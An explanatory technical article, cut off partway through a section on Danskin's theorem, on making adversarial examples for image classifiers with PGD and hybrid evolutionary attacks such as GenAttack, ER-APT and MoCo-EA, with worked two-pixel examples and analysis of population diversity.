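# Combining gradient attacks with evolutionary search to make more diverse adversarial examples

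## Adversarial examples, PGD and evolutionary search

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to a photograph of a cat so that the model labels it "truck", though a person still sees a cat. Researchers use adversarial examples to test how fragile a model is and to train models to be more robust. The standard way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a single point and follows the gradient, repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error. Some newer attacks, called hybrid attacks, also use the gradient, but they keep a population of altered images and breed new ones from them, as evolutionary algorithms do. Their designers hope to find examples that are more varied or that PGD would miss.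 Whether they succeed depends a good deal on what PGD can already find in one run or many.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ with correct label $y$, producing $x+\delta$. The attacker must keep the size of $\delta$, measured by a norm, within a budget $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $x+\delta$, so a perturbation of +0.10 on one pixel and −0.10 on another measures 0.10 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 0.14 in $\ell_2$. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, commonly use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its 0–255 scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*,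 require an adversarial example to stay within the budget, remain a valid image, and receive its highest classifier score for a class other than $y$.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines white-box access as full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights and of any defence around it, except the random numbers the defence draws at test time. A white-box attacker can compute gradients by backpropagation, as in training. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, so estimating gradients takes many queries. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calculates that one full gradient estimate for Inception-v3, which classifies colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, takes 536,406 queries, at two per colour value.

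Adversarial examples can also transfer to another model or another image. An example transfers between models if it was made against model A but also fools model B. Black-box attackers can use this by training a substitute for the target, attacking the substitute with gradients and sending the results to the target. A perturbation $\delta$ transfers between images if it still fools the model when added to a different photograph from the one it was made for. Measuring transfer between models provides no information about transfer between images.

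### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use PGD as one repeated update. In terms of the perturbation it reads:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ for its loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign throws away the sizes and keeps only up or down, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$. That makes sense under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which counts only the largest change: once one pixel has moved by $\alpha$, moving the rest is free. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings the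 result back into the budget by clipping each pixel's change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. (The method climbs the loss. The word "descent" is there because it descends on the loss with its sign flipped.)

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.50, and a model with two classes. Let the budget be 0.10 and the step size 0.06, and suppose that the loss near this image is

$$L = 0.60 + 2\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 30\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

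This invented function is easy to differentiate, and its gradient is $(2 - 30\delta_2,\; 1 - 30\delta_1)$. If $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, the model misclassifies the input once $L$ passes about 0.69.

| Step | Gradient at current point | Signs | $\delta$ after the move | $\delta$ after clipping | Loss |
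|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0, 0) | 0.60 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (+, +) | (0.06, 0.06) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.8) | (+, −) | (0.12, 0.00) | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.80 |

The model is still right after step 1 but wrong after step 2, so the pixels (0.60, 0.50) are an adversarial example. Pixel 2 went up and then came back down because brightening pixel 1 flipped the sign of pixel 2's gradient. Two more steps lead to (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 1.00 and clipping undoes every further move. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single step, would have used the whole budget to move in the direction of the first pair of signs and landed on (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is back at 0.60.

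PGD is therefore a "single-direction" attack only in the narrow sense that each starting point leads to one path and one endpoint. The path can bend, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

The simplest way to get more endpoints is to use restarts, which are fresh runs from other random points inside the budget. In the two-pixel example, a restart begins at (−0.05, 0.08), where the gradient is (−0.4, 2.5). It moves to (−0.11, 0.14) and, after clipping, stops at (−0.10, 0.10). The loss there is 0.80, lower than before but enough to fool the model, and the perturbation is the opposite of the earlier one. Each step of a run needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so ten restarts of 100 steps require 1,000 of each. A fair comparison at matched compute gives a rival method the same number of passes.

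Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, looking for an endpoint with an unusually high loss, and found none. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but allowed that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find. A hybrid attack could be designed to find those peaks. It could also be designed to produce a more varied set of perturbations, which doesn't require any of them to have a higher loss.

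### Adversarial training

The same paper gives the standard formula for training a model to withstand such attacks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The training objective is to find the weights that minimize the average loss when each training input has the worst perturbation allowed by the budget. Finding that worst perturbation exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. At each training step, they attack the current batch of images using the current weights, then update the weights on the perturbed images, much as in ordinary training.

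If the true maximum loss for an input is low, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD is weaker evidence of robustness. A better search, if one exists, could help training by finding harmful perturbations that PGD misses.

### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally classified correctly that it misclassifies after the attack. Neither number means much without the name of the attack, because a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

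Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this problem. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. For 48 of 49 defended models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points.

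AutoAttack gets some variety by combining two versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB did not fool the model on any image and left accuracy at 79.28%. The two PGD versions reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. A hybrid attack therefore has to beat AutoAttack, not just plain PGD.

When random search outperforms gradient attacks by that much, the gradients are suspect. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when a defence has made them missing or misleading, so that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. A defence can cause this with operations that have no usable derivative, with randomness, or with a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated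 gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partly by repairing or replacing the gradient.

They also list warning signs, among them black-box attacks that beat white-box ones and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case, so a model can show none of them and still have obfuscated gradients. If an evolutionary search beats PGD on some model, the search may be better, or the model's gradients may be obfuscated, in which case a gradient attack adapted to work around the obfuscation might do just as well.

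### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms need no gradient. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe them as a loop. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates and scores each one with a fitness function. It then selects parents by fitness, varies them to make offspring, chooses the next generation from the parents and offspring, and repeats.

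GenAttack, the black-box attack by Alzantot and colleagues, applies a version of this loop to images:

- The population is a set of copies of one image, each with its own random noise inside the budget.
- Fitness is high when the model gives a high probability to the wrong label that the attacker wants and low probabilities to the others.
- Selection draws pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
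- Crossover builds a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other.
- Mutation adds random noise to some of the child's pixels, and clipping returns the child to the budget, just as in PGD.
- Elitism carries the fittest candidate into the next generation unchanged, so that the best score so far never gets lost.

Crossover can combine two successful adversarial examples into a child that fails. In the two-pixel example, (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, 0.10) both fool the model. A child that takes one pixel from each is either (0.10, 0.10), with a loss of 0.60, or (−0.10, −0.10), with a loss of zero, and neither fools the model. Selection will remove such children, but the attacker must first run a forward pass to score them. The invented loss in this example makes the two pixels interact strongly, so crossover may fail less often on real images.

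On CIFAR-10, GenAttack needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries. This is little evidence of how GenAttack would compare with PGD, because a white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from one backward pass.

GenAttack adapts a set of candidates. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) distinguishes such population-based methods from methods that adapt a probability distribution over candidates. Modern evolution strategies are mostly of this distribution-based sort, although the original ones, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s, kept the best candidates and mutated them. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains the best-known modern version, CMA-ES. Each generation draws candidates from a normal distribution,

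$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

and ranks them by fitness. The algorithm then moves the mean $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones, and adapts the covariance matrix $C$, which sets the shape of the cloud, and the step size $\sigma$, which sets its overall width.

Natural evolution strategies, which Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) describe in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, come even closer to gradient methods. They use the scores of the sampled points to estimate the gradient of expected fitness with respect to the distribution's parameters, then update the parameters in that direction.

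These methods are hard to apply to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a full covariance matrix would have about 4.7 million distinct entries. Wierstra and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal in high dimensions, which discards the information about how pixels vary together. Using a normal distribution also limits variety because its samples cluster around a single peak, whereas a population can keep candidates in several distant places at once.

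### Memetic algorithms

A memetic algorithm adds local search to a population search. After crossover and mutation produce a child, the local search improves it before selection. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) notes that the local search can be a gradient method. A few steps of PGD can fill this role. Many hybrid attacks are easiest to understand as memetic algorithms in which evolutionary search provides the starting points and gradient steps improve them.

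*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) describes two ways to use the improvement. In Lamarckian evolution, the improved candidate replaces the child, while in Baldwinian evolution, the child stays as it was but receives the fitness of its improved version. The candidate (−0.05, 0.08) from the two-pixel example has a loss of 0.70, and PGD moves it to (−0.10, 0.10), where the loss is 0.80. A Lamarckian algorithm keeps (−0.10, 0.10), while a Baldwinian one keeps (−0.05, 0.08) and scores it at 0.80. Lamarckian evolution can reduce variety, because if PGD moves several members of the population to the same endpoint, the population then holds several copies of it.

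Benito and colleagues compared the methods on graph problems, where a local step helped consistently. One task was to find the largest group of nodes with no links between them. On one set of large random graphs, plain evolution averaged 30.73 nodes, the Lamarckian version 37.79 and the Baldwinian version 42.06. The local step in this task only repaired invalid groups, though. A second task was to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. There the local step was a true hill climb, and plain evolution came within 5% of the best version in every case.

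These are discrete puzzles with far fewer variables than a photograph, so the sizes of the gains do not carry over to adversarial examples. Earlier theoretical work reviewed in the same paper is more useful here. It found that local search helps greatly when each local peak has a close neighbour from which a new climb leads higher, and that memetic algorithms can perform very badly when peaks lack such neighbours.

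## How selection, mutation and crossover are added to gradient steps

Hybrid attacks differ in where they place gradient steps in the evolutionary loop. *GenGradAttack* (Agarwal and Pope, 2024) applies them after crossover to improve each new child. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the method ER-APT, applies them first. Every member of the population moves along its gradient before selection, mutation or crossover. *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses them inside crossover to bend the path that connects two parents. The order matters for variety because a gradient step can erase the random changes that came before it.

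### GenAttack, the ancestor without gradients

GenAttack's loop of selection, crossover and mutation is the template for GenGradAttack and for the baseline that MoCo-EA modifies. If $t$ is the target label (the wrong label that the attacker wants) and $f(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to label $j$, the fitness of a candidate $x$ is

$$F(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f(x)_j$$

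This is negative as long as the target label has less than half of the total probability, as it does for most of an attack. To choose parents, Alzantot and colleagues turn the fitness values into probabilities with a softmax, so member $i$'s chance is proportional to $\exp(F_i/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly selection favours the fittest. With fitness values of −1 and −2, the better candidate is 2.7 times as likely as the other to become a parent at $\tau = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$.

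Crossover takes each colour value from the first parent with probability $p = F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ and otherwise from the second. As written, the formula favours the less fit parent when both fitness values are negative. For example, if $F_1 = -2$ and $F_2 = -1$, then $p = 2/3$. The rule works as intended only with positive scores, such as the softmax probabilities.

Mutation then adds uniform noise between $-\alpha\varepsilon$ and $\alpha\varepsilon$ to each colour value with probability $\rho$. (This $\alpha$ is not PGD's step size.) On CIFAR-10, Alzantot and colleagues set $\rho = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, so about 154 of the 3,072 colour values receive noise of magnitude up to $\varepsilon$. They use a population of only six because each member requires one query per generation. Larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total.

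Photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, have far more colour values. For these, GenAttack evolves a smaller noise pattern and stretches it to the size of the photograph, so each evolved number shifts several neighbouring pixels. It also lowers $\rho$ and $\alpha$ whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations.

GenAttack stops as soon as the fittest member of its population gets the target label, so it returns only one perturbation. The other members only help to find it. Using a population this way may improve the search without producing a varied set of adversarial examples.

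### GenGradAttack: a gradient step for each child

Agarwal and Pope keep GenAttack's fitness function, softmax selection and crossover, and add a gradient step. Because their attack is black-box, it estimates the gradient with central differences:

$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+h) - f(x-h)}{2h}$$

The attack then subtracts the mean of the estimated gradient from every component, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learning rate and adds the result to the child. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, whereas this rule moves pixels with steeper gradients further. Subtracting the mean can also move a pixel in the direction that lowers the loss. At the start of the first two-pixel example, the gradient was (2, 1), which becomes (1, −1) after rescaling, so pixel 2 gets darker although brightening it would raise the loss. The step as a whole still raises the loss, and subtracting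 the mean has little effect when the gradient's components average close to zero.

In the paper's pseudocode, every generation includes a gradient step between crossover and mutation, although the abstract describes a genetic search followed by gradient-based fine-tuning, which sounds like a single round at the end. The next line of the pseudocode applies mutation to the child as it was before the gradient step. This is presumably a misprint, because it would discard the improvement and leave plain GenAttack with extra queries.

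The query counts also make it unclear what the attack computes. A full gradient estimate for Inception-v3 takes more than half a million queries, but Agarwal and Pope report a median of 7,254 for a successful attack on that model. Either the attack estimates only a small part of the gradient, or the count omits the queries used to estimate it.

### One iteration of ER-APT

ER-APT is a white-box method, so it can use the true gradient. Jia and colleagues use it in adversarial training for CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". They keep CLIP's weights fixed and train a small number of extra vectors, called prompts, that go into the model alongside the image and the text, so there are far fewer numbers to update. ER-APT supplies several perturbations for each training image instead of one.

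The attack begins with $N$ perturbations, each drawn uniformly at random within the budget. Jia and colleagues use $N = 9$. Iteration $t$ runs as follows, where $L(\delta)$ is the model's loss on $x+\delta$.

**Gradient step.** Every member takes one step of PGD, from $\delta_i^{t-1}$ to $\delta_i^{t}$.

**Selection.** A member's fitness is its loss after this step, $F_i = L(\delta_i^t)$. The attack ranks all $N$ members by fitness and keeps the top third.

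**Mutation.** Each survivor $\delta_s$ produces one mutant. Every colour value receives its own random noise $\xi$:

$$\delta_m = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\delta_s + \xi\right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{U}(-\phi\varepsilon,\, \phi\varepsilon)$$

The number $\phi$ sets the strength of the noise. The paper sets it to 0.1, so mutation changes a value by at most a tenth of the budget.

**Crossover.** The attack draws two different survivors, $\delta_{p_1}$ and $\delta_{p_2}$, and takes a weighted average of them with a random weight:

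$$\delta_c = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[\lambda\,\delta_{p_1} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{p_2}\right], \qquad \lambda \sim \mathcal{U}(0,1)$$

It does this $N/3$ times. The child blends its parents using one weight for the whole image, instead of taking some pixels from each.

The survivors, mutants and crossover children make up the next population, which again has $N$ members. After the last iteration, training uses only the survivors, which are a third of the population.

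That final rule has a large effect because Jia and colleagues run only two iterations. The first takes a gradient step, selects three members, and creates three mutants and three children. The second takes another gradient step and selects the three perturbations for training. Mutation and crossover therefore happen only once, and a full gradient step follows them before the final selection.

Over a long run, GenGradAttack and ER-APT would differ less than they first appear to, because a gradient step follows crossover in both. They still differ in when they add mutation noise. GenGradAttack, if its pseudocode is corrected, adds it after the gradient step, so the next fitness score includes the noise. ER-APT adds it before the gradient step, so that step can remove it.

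### A worked example with six perturbations

Suppose that an image has two pixels, $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale, and the population has six members. Let the step size also be 8, because Jia and colleagues set the step size equal to the budget (both are 1/255 in their experiments). Let the loss be another invented function,

$$L = 0.20 + 0.05\,\delta_1 + 0.005\,\delta_2 + 0.005\,\delta_2^2$$

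Its gradient always points towards higher values of pixel 1. For pixel 2, it points towards higher values when the pixel is above −0.5 and lower values when it is below, so there are two peaks, one at each end of the pixel's range. As before, the model makes a mistake once the loss passes about 0.69.

| Random start | Signs of the gradient | After the step | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (+, +) | (8, 8) | 0.96 | kept |
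| (2, −5) | (+, −) | (8, −8) | 0.88 | kept |
| (−1, −7) | (+, −) | (7, −8) | 0.83 | dropped |
| (−3, 6) | (+, +) | (5, 8) | 0.81 | dropped |
| (−4, 1) | (+, +) | (4, 8) | 0.76 | dropped |
| (−6, −2) | (+, −) | (2, −8) | 0.58 | dropped |

Selection keeps the top two, one from each peak. Mutation can move each pixel by up to 0.8. Suppose the noise for (8, 8) is (0.6, −0.4), which gives (8.6, 7.6) and, after clipping, (8, 7.6). For (8, −8) the noise is (−0.3, 0.5), which gives (7.7, −7.5).

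Crossover then averages the two survivors. With a weight of 0.25 on (8, −8) and 0.75 on (8, 8), the child's second pixel is $0.25 \times (-8) + 0.75 \times 8 = 4$, so the child is (8, 4). A second draw puts a weight of 0.60 on (8, −8) and gives (8, −1.6). Element-wise crossover, as in GenAttack, could not produce either child. When both parents are corners of the budget, it can only return corners, and here it could only return one of the parents because they share a first pixel.

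| Member of the new population | Made by | Loss | After the second gradient step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | selection | 0.96 | (8, 8) | 0.96 |
| (8, −8) | selection | 0.88 | (8, −8) | 0.88 |
| (8, 7.6) | mutation | 0.93 | (8, 8) | 0.96 |
| (7.7, −7.5) | mutation | 0.83 | (8, −8) | 0.88 |
| (8, 4) | crossover | 0.70 | (8, 8) | 0.96 |
| (8, −1.6) | crossover | 0.60 | (8, −8) | 0.88 |

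The new population has six different members, but the second gradient step moves them to only two points, with three members at each. The final selection keeps the two members with the highest loss. Both are at (8, 8), so training would receive the same perturbation twice. Six ordinary two-step PGD runs from the same random starts would also end with three at each point, and keeping the top two would give the same result.

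The invented loss makes this collapse complete, which is unlikely on a real image with thousands of pixels, but the mechanism is general. When the step size equals the budget, a gradient step pushes a pixel's change to the edge of the budget whenever that change already has the same sign as the pixel's gradient, whatever its size. Population members then no longer differ in the size of their changes at those pixels.

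If the loss were exactly linear near the image, the gradient would have the same signs for every member of the population. The first step would give each pixel's change the sign set by the gradient, and the second would push the change to the limit of the budget. Averaging two members' changes would preserve those signs. Mutation could reverse the sign of the change for about one pixel in 80, but the next step would bring it back to at least nine tenths of the budget. The final perturbations would therefore be nearly identical.

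Variety therefore has to come from curvature in the loss, which makes the gradient's signs differ between members. Jia and colleagues argue that the loss of a vision-language model is highly nonlinear. But ordinary restarts would benefit from the same curvature, so the natural control for ER-APT is to run two-step PGD nine times and keep the three endpoints with the highest loss.

### Which operators widen the population

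Jia and colleagues write that mutation and crossover explicitly enforce diversity, but they do not calculate how much either operator changes the spread of the population. The short calculations below are not from their paper.

Selection narrows the population without creating new perturbations. In ER-APT, it drops six of nine perturbations after a single gradient step, so all later ones descend from three random starts. Each crossover child lies on the line segment between two survivors, and each mutant differs from a survivor by at most a tenth of the perturbation budget at every pixel. Nine independent restarts would still have perturbations from all nine starts at this point. GenAttack's softmax selection narrows the population less at high temperatures, because a weak candidate keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

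Mutation widens the population, but only a little in ER-APT. A uniform distribution from $-\phi\varepsilon$ to $\phi\varepsilon$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi) = \frac{(2\phi\varepsilon)^2}{12} = \frac{\phi^2\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

which mutation adds to each coordinate (each colour value of the perturbation) before clipping. The random starting points have variance $\varepsilon^2/3$ per coordinate. With $\phi = 0.1$, mutation therefore adds one hundredth of the variance that the population had at the start.

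Clipping reduces this variation further. If a coordinate is already at the edge of the budget, half of the possible noise would push it outside, and the projection removes that half. The variance then falls to $5\phi^2\varepsilon^2/48$, less than a third of its value without clipping. With ER-APT's step size, about half of all coordinates are at the edge after the first gradient step, because half of the random starts were already on the side that the gradient favours.

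Linear crossover narrows the population. Let $A$ and $B$ be the values of one coordinate in two independent parents, both with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a fixed weight $\lambda$, the child $C = \lambda A + (1-\lambda)B$ still has mean $\mu$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(C \mid \lambda) = \left(\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right)\sigma^2$$

Both $\lambda^2$ and $(1-\lambda)^2$ average 1/3 when $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The overall variance is therefore

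$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\sigma^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma^2$$

So crossover children have two thirds of their parents' variance. In ER-APT, they have only half the variance of the three survivors, measured around the survivors' mean, because the two parents are different survivors and tend to lie on opposite sides of that mean.

A child of linear crossover also always lies in its parents' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. For two parents, this is the line segment between them. Since both parents are within the budget, every point on the segment is too, so the projection in the crossover formula has no effect. Linear crossover can fill gaps between perturbations the attack has already found, but it cannot reach a region beyond them.

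ER-APT makes equal numbers of mutants and crossover children, so the two operators can be compared directly. At each coordinate, mutation adds $\phi^2\varepsilon^2/3$ to the variance of the mutants, and crossover between independent parents removes $\sigma^2/3$ from that of the children, where $\sigma$ is the survivors' standard deviation. These amounts are equal when $\sigma = \phi\varepsilon$, a tenth of the budget. If $\sigma$ is larger, crossover removes more variance than mutation adds, even before clipping. In the worked example, the survivors' second pixels were 8 and −8, so their standard deviation was the whole budget.

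Element-wise crossover instead copies each of the child's coordinates from one parent or the other, so the variance per coordinate stays at $\sigma^2$. The child can also lie far from the line between its parents. If the parents differ at $k$ coordinates, there are $2^k$ possible children, including the parents themselves. But crossover reaches this wider range by breaking up patterns that span many pixels, and some of those patterns may be what fools the model. In the first two-pixel example, this is how two successful parents, (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, 0.10), produced children that failed.

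Gradient steps can increase or decrease a population's spread. Two members on opposite sides of a valley in the loss move apart, while two on the same slope end up closer together or at the same point. Variance is only a rough measure of diversity, because a population with three copies of each of two distant points has a large variance but contains only two different perturbations.

### Selection that rewards difference

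Ranking by loss does not reward a candidate for differing from the others. In the worked example, it selected two copies of (8, 8) over one perturbation from each peak, because the second copy had a loss of 0.96 and (8, −8) had a loss of only 0.88. Stronger mutation would not have changed this. Evolutionary algorithms have several established ways to preserve variety during selection.

One method is niching, which makes candidates compete mainly with similar ones. In a version called crowding, a new candidate can replace only the existing member that most resembles it. The three copies of (8, 8) would then compete for one place, leaving another for (8, −8).

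A distance penalty builds difference into the fitness score. If the attacker has already chosen a set $S$ of perturbations, it could choose the next one by

$$F(\delta) = L(\delta) + \beta \min_{\delta' \in S} \|\delta - \delta'\|_2$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a unit of distance is worth. In this form the penalty for closeness appears as a bonus for distance. After choosing (8, 8), an attacker with $\beta = 0.01$ would score another copy at 0.96 and (8, −8) at $0.88 + 0.16 = 1.04$. The second place would go to (8, −8), at the price of a slightly lower loss. If $\beta$ is too large, however, the attacker will choose distant perturbations that do not fool the model at all.

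An archive avoids the need to trade loss against distance. The designer divides possible candidates into cells by some feature, and the search keeps the best candidate found in each cell. For an image attack, the feature might be the model's wrong label, so a strong "truck" perturbation could not displace a weaker "dog" one. Dong and colleagues describe such quality-diversity methods, which search for candidates that are good and behave differently from one another. Researchers have used them to find text prompts that make AI systems fail in different ways.

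All three approaches depend on how the designer defines difference. Two perturbations may be far apart in pixel values but exploit the same weakness in the model, and then a distance penalty would reward variety of little use. None of the approaches needs many extra passes through the network, because computing the distance between two perturbations does not involve the model, and the pass that measures fitness also gives the wrong label. GenAttack, GenGradAttack and ER-APT do not use any of these approaches.

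### MoCo-EA: crossover along a curve

MoCo-EA stands for Mode Connectivity Evolutionary Attack. Kim and colleagues use "mode connectivity" to mean that two successful perturbations are joined by a continuous path of perturbations that also succeed. Their crossover searches for such a path and takes children from it.

The rest of the attack is a standard evolutionary loop with a population of 30. Perturbations that succeed rank above those that fail, and within each group, those that leave less confidence in the correct label rank higher. The attack chooses each parent by drawing three members at random and taking the highest-ranked. Each pair of parents produces two children, and mutation adds normally distributed noise to one child in five. The noise has a standard deviation of $0.02\varepsilon$, about a third of that in ER-APT's mutation. The next generation consists of the five best existing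 members and the 25 best children.

For crossover, the attack joins the parents $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ with a quadratic Bézier curve:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2(1-t)t\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The curve starts at $\delta_1$ when $t = 0$ and ends at $\delta_2$ when $t = 1$. In between, it bends towards the control point $\delta_c$ but does not normally pass through it. The attack first places $\delta_c$ halfway between the parents, which makes the curve a straight line containing exactly the points that ER-APT's crossover could produce.

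The attack then takes five gradient steps on $\delta_c$. At each step it measures the loss at three points on the curve, $t = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.75$, after projecting them into the budget, and moves $\delta_c$ so as to raise the sum. Leaving the projection aside, the gradient for the control point is

$$0.375\,\nabla L(B(0.25)) + 0.5\,\nabla L(B(0.5)) + 0.375\,\nabla L(B(0.75))$$

because $\delta_c$ has those weights in the formula for the curve. The control point can leave the budget, since the projection applies only to points on the curve.

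Finally, the attack scores several points on the curve and keeps two as children, the best with $t$ below 0.5 and the best with $t$ above 0.5. This prevents both children from coming from the same half of the curve. No other step in the four attacks deliberately separates the candidates it keeps. Children of different pairs can still be alike.

The first two-pixel example, with a budget of 0.10 and $L = 0.60 + 2\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 30\delta_1\delta_2$, shows the effect of bending the line between its two successful perturbations, (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, 0.10). The control point $\delta_c$ starts at (0, 0), where the formula above gives a gradient of (2.5, 1.25), so both of its pixels should rise. The table compares the straight line with the curve that results if $\delta_c$ reaches (0.10, 0.10).

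| Point on the path | Straight line | Loss | Curve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.25$ | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.725 | (0.0875, −0.0125) | 0.795 |
| $t = 0.50$ | (0, 0) | 0.600 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.675 |
| $t = 0.75$ | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.625 | (−0.0125, 0.0875) | 0.695 |

Bending the path raises the loss at all three points. The last point now just fools the model, but the midpoint still doesn't. No curve between these two perturbations can fool the model along its whole length, because every curve has to cross the line where both pixels change by the same amount. The loss on that line never exceeds 0.675, which is too low to fool the model. Connectivity therefore has to be tested on real models.

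Kim and colleagues sampled points between pairs of successful PGD perturbations, along either a straight line or an optimized curve. On ImageNet, when both perturbations were for the same image, every sampled point on the curve fooled the model. On the straight line, every point did so under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, and 97.6% did under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of all changes. The curve made a large difference only when the perturbations came from two different images and a point had to fool the model on both. In that case, at least 98.6% of points on the curves succeeded, compared with 12% to 37% on straight lines, depending on the norm and on whether the images shared a class.

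The evolutionary attack works on one image at a time, and in that case a straight line would usually have been enough to connect two successful perturbations. Its crossover also never combines two successful perturbations. The attack evaluates the population at the start of each generation and stops if any member has succeeded, so the parents in any crossover have both failed. Evidence that successful perturbations are connected therefore cannot directly explain why crossover between failed ones works.

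A simpler explanation is that Bézier crossover contains a short gradient attack. Each pair of parents gets five gradient steps, each using the loss at three points, and the attack usually succeeds after one or two generations. Kim and colleagues compared it with an evolutionary baseline that used element-wise crossover and no gradients, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the curve from that of the gradient. A baseline that took the same number of gradient steps from the midpoint of two parents, or from the parents themselves, would separate the two.

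Bézier crossover can produce more varied children than linear crossover because the gradient can move the control point off the line between the parents. Children can then lie outside the convex hull of the whole population, in directions that no member had explored.

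## Theoretical arguments for and against training on many examples per input

Even if a hybrid attack produces a varied population, training on all of it may not help. Adversarial training tries to lower the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. A theorem from 1967 gives conditions under which training needs only the perturbation that causes this loss, and adding weaker ones makes the update less accurate. Most arguments for training on varied examples depend on those conditions failing.

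### Danskin's theorem

Let the worst-case loss on one image be

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Training needs the gradient of $\varphi$ with respect to the weights. This looks hard to compute, because changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. By Danskin's theorem, training can ignore that shift. If the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and only one perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

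$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

So training can find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed, and treat $x+\delta^*$ as an ordinary training image.

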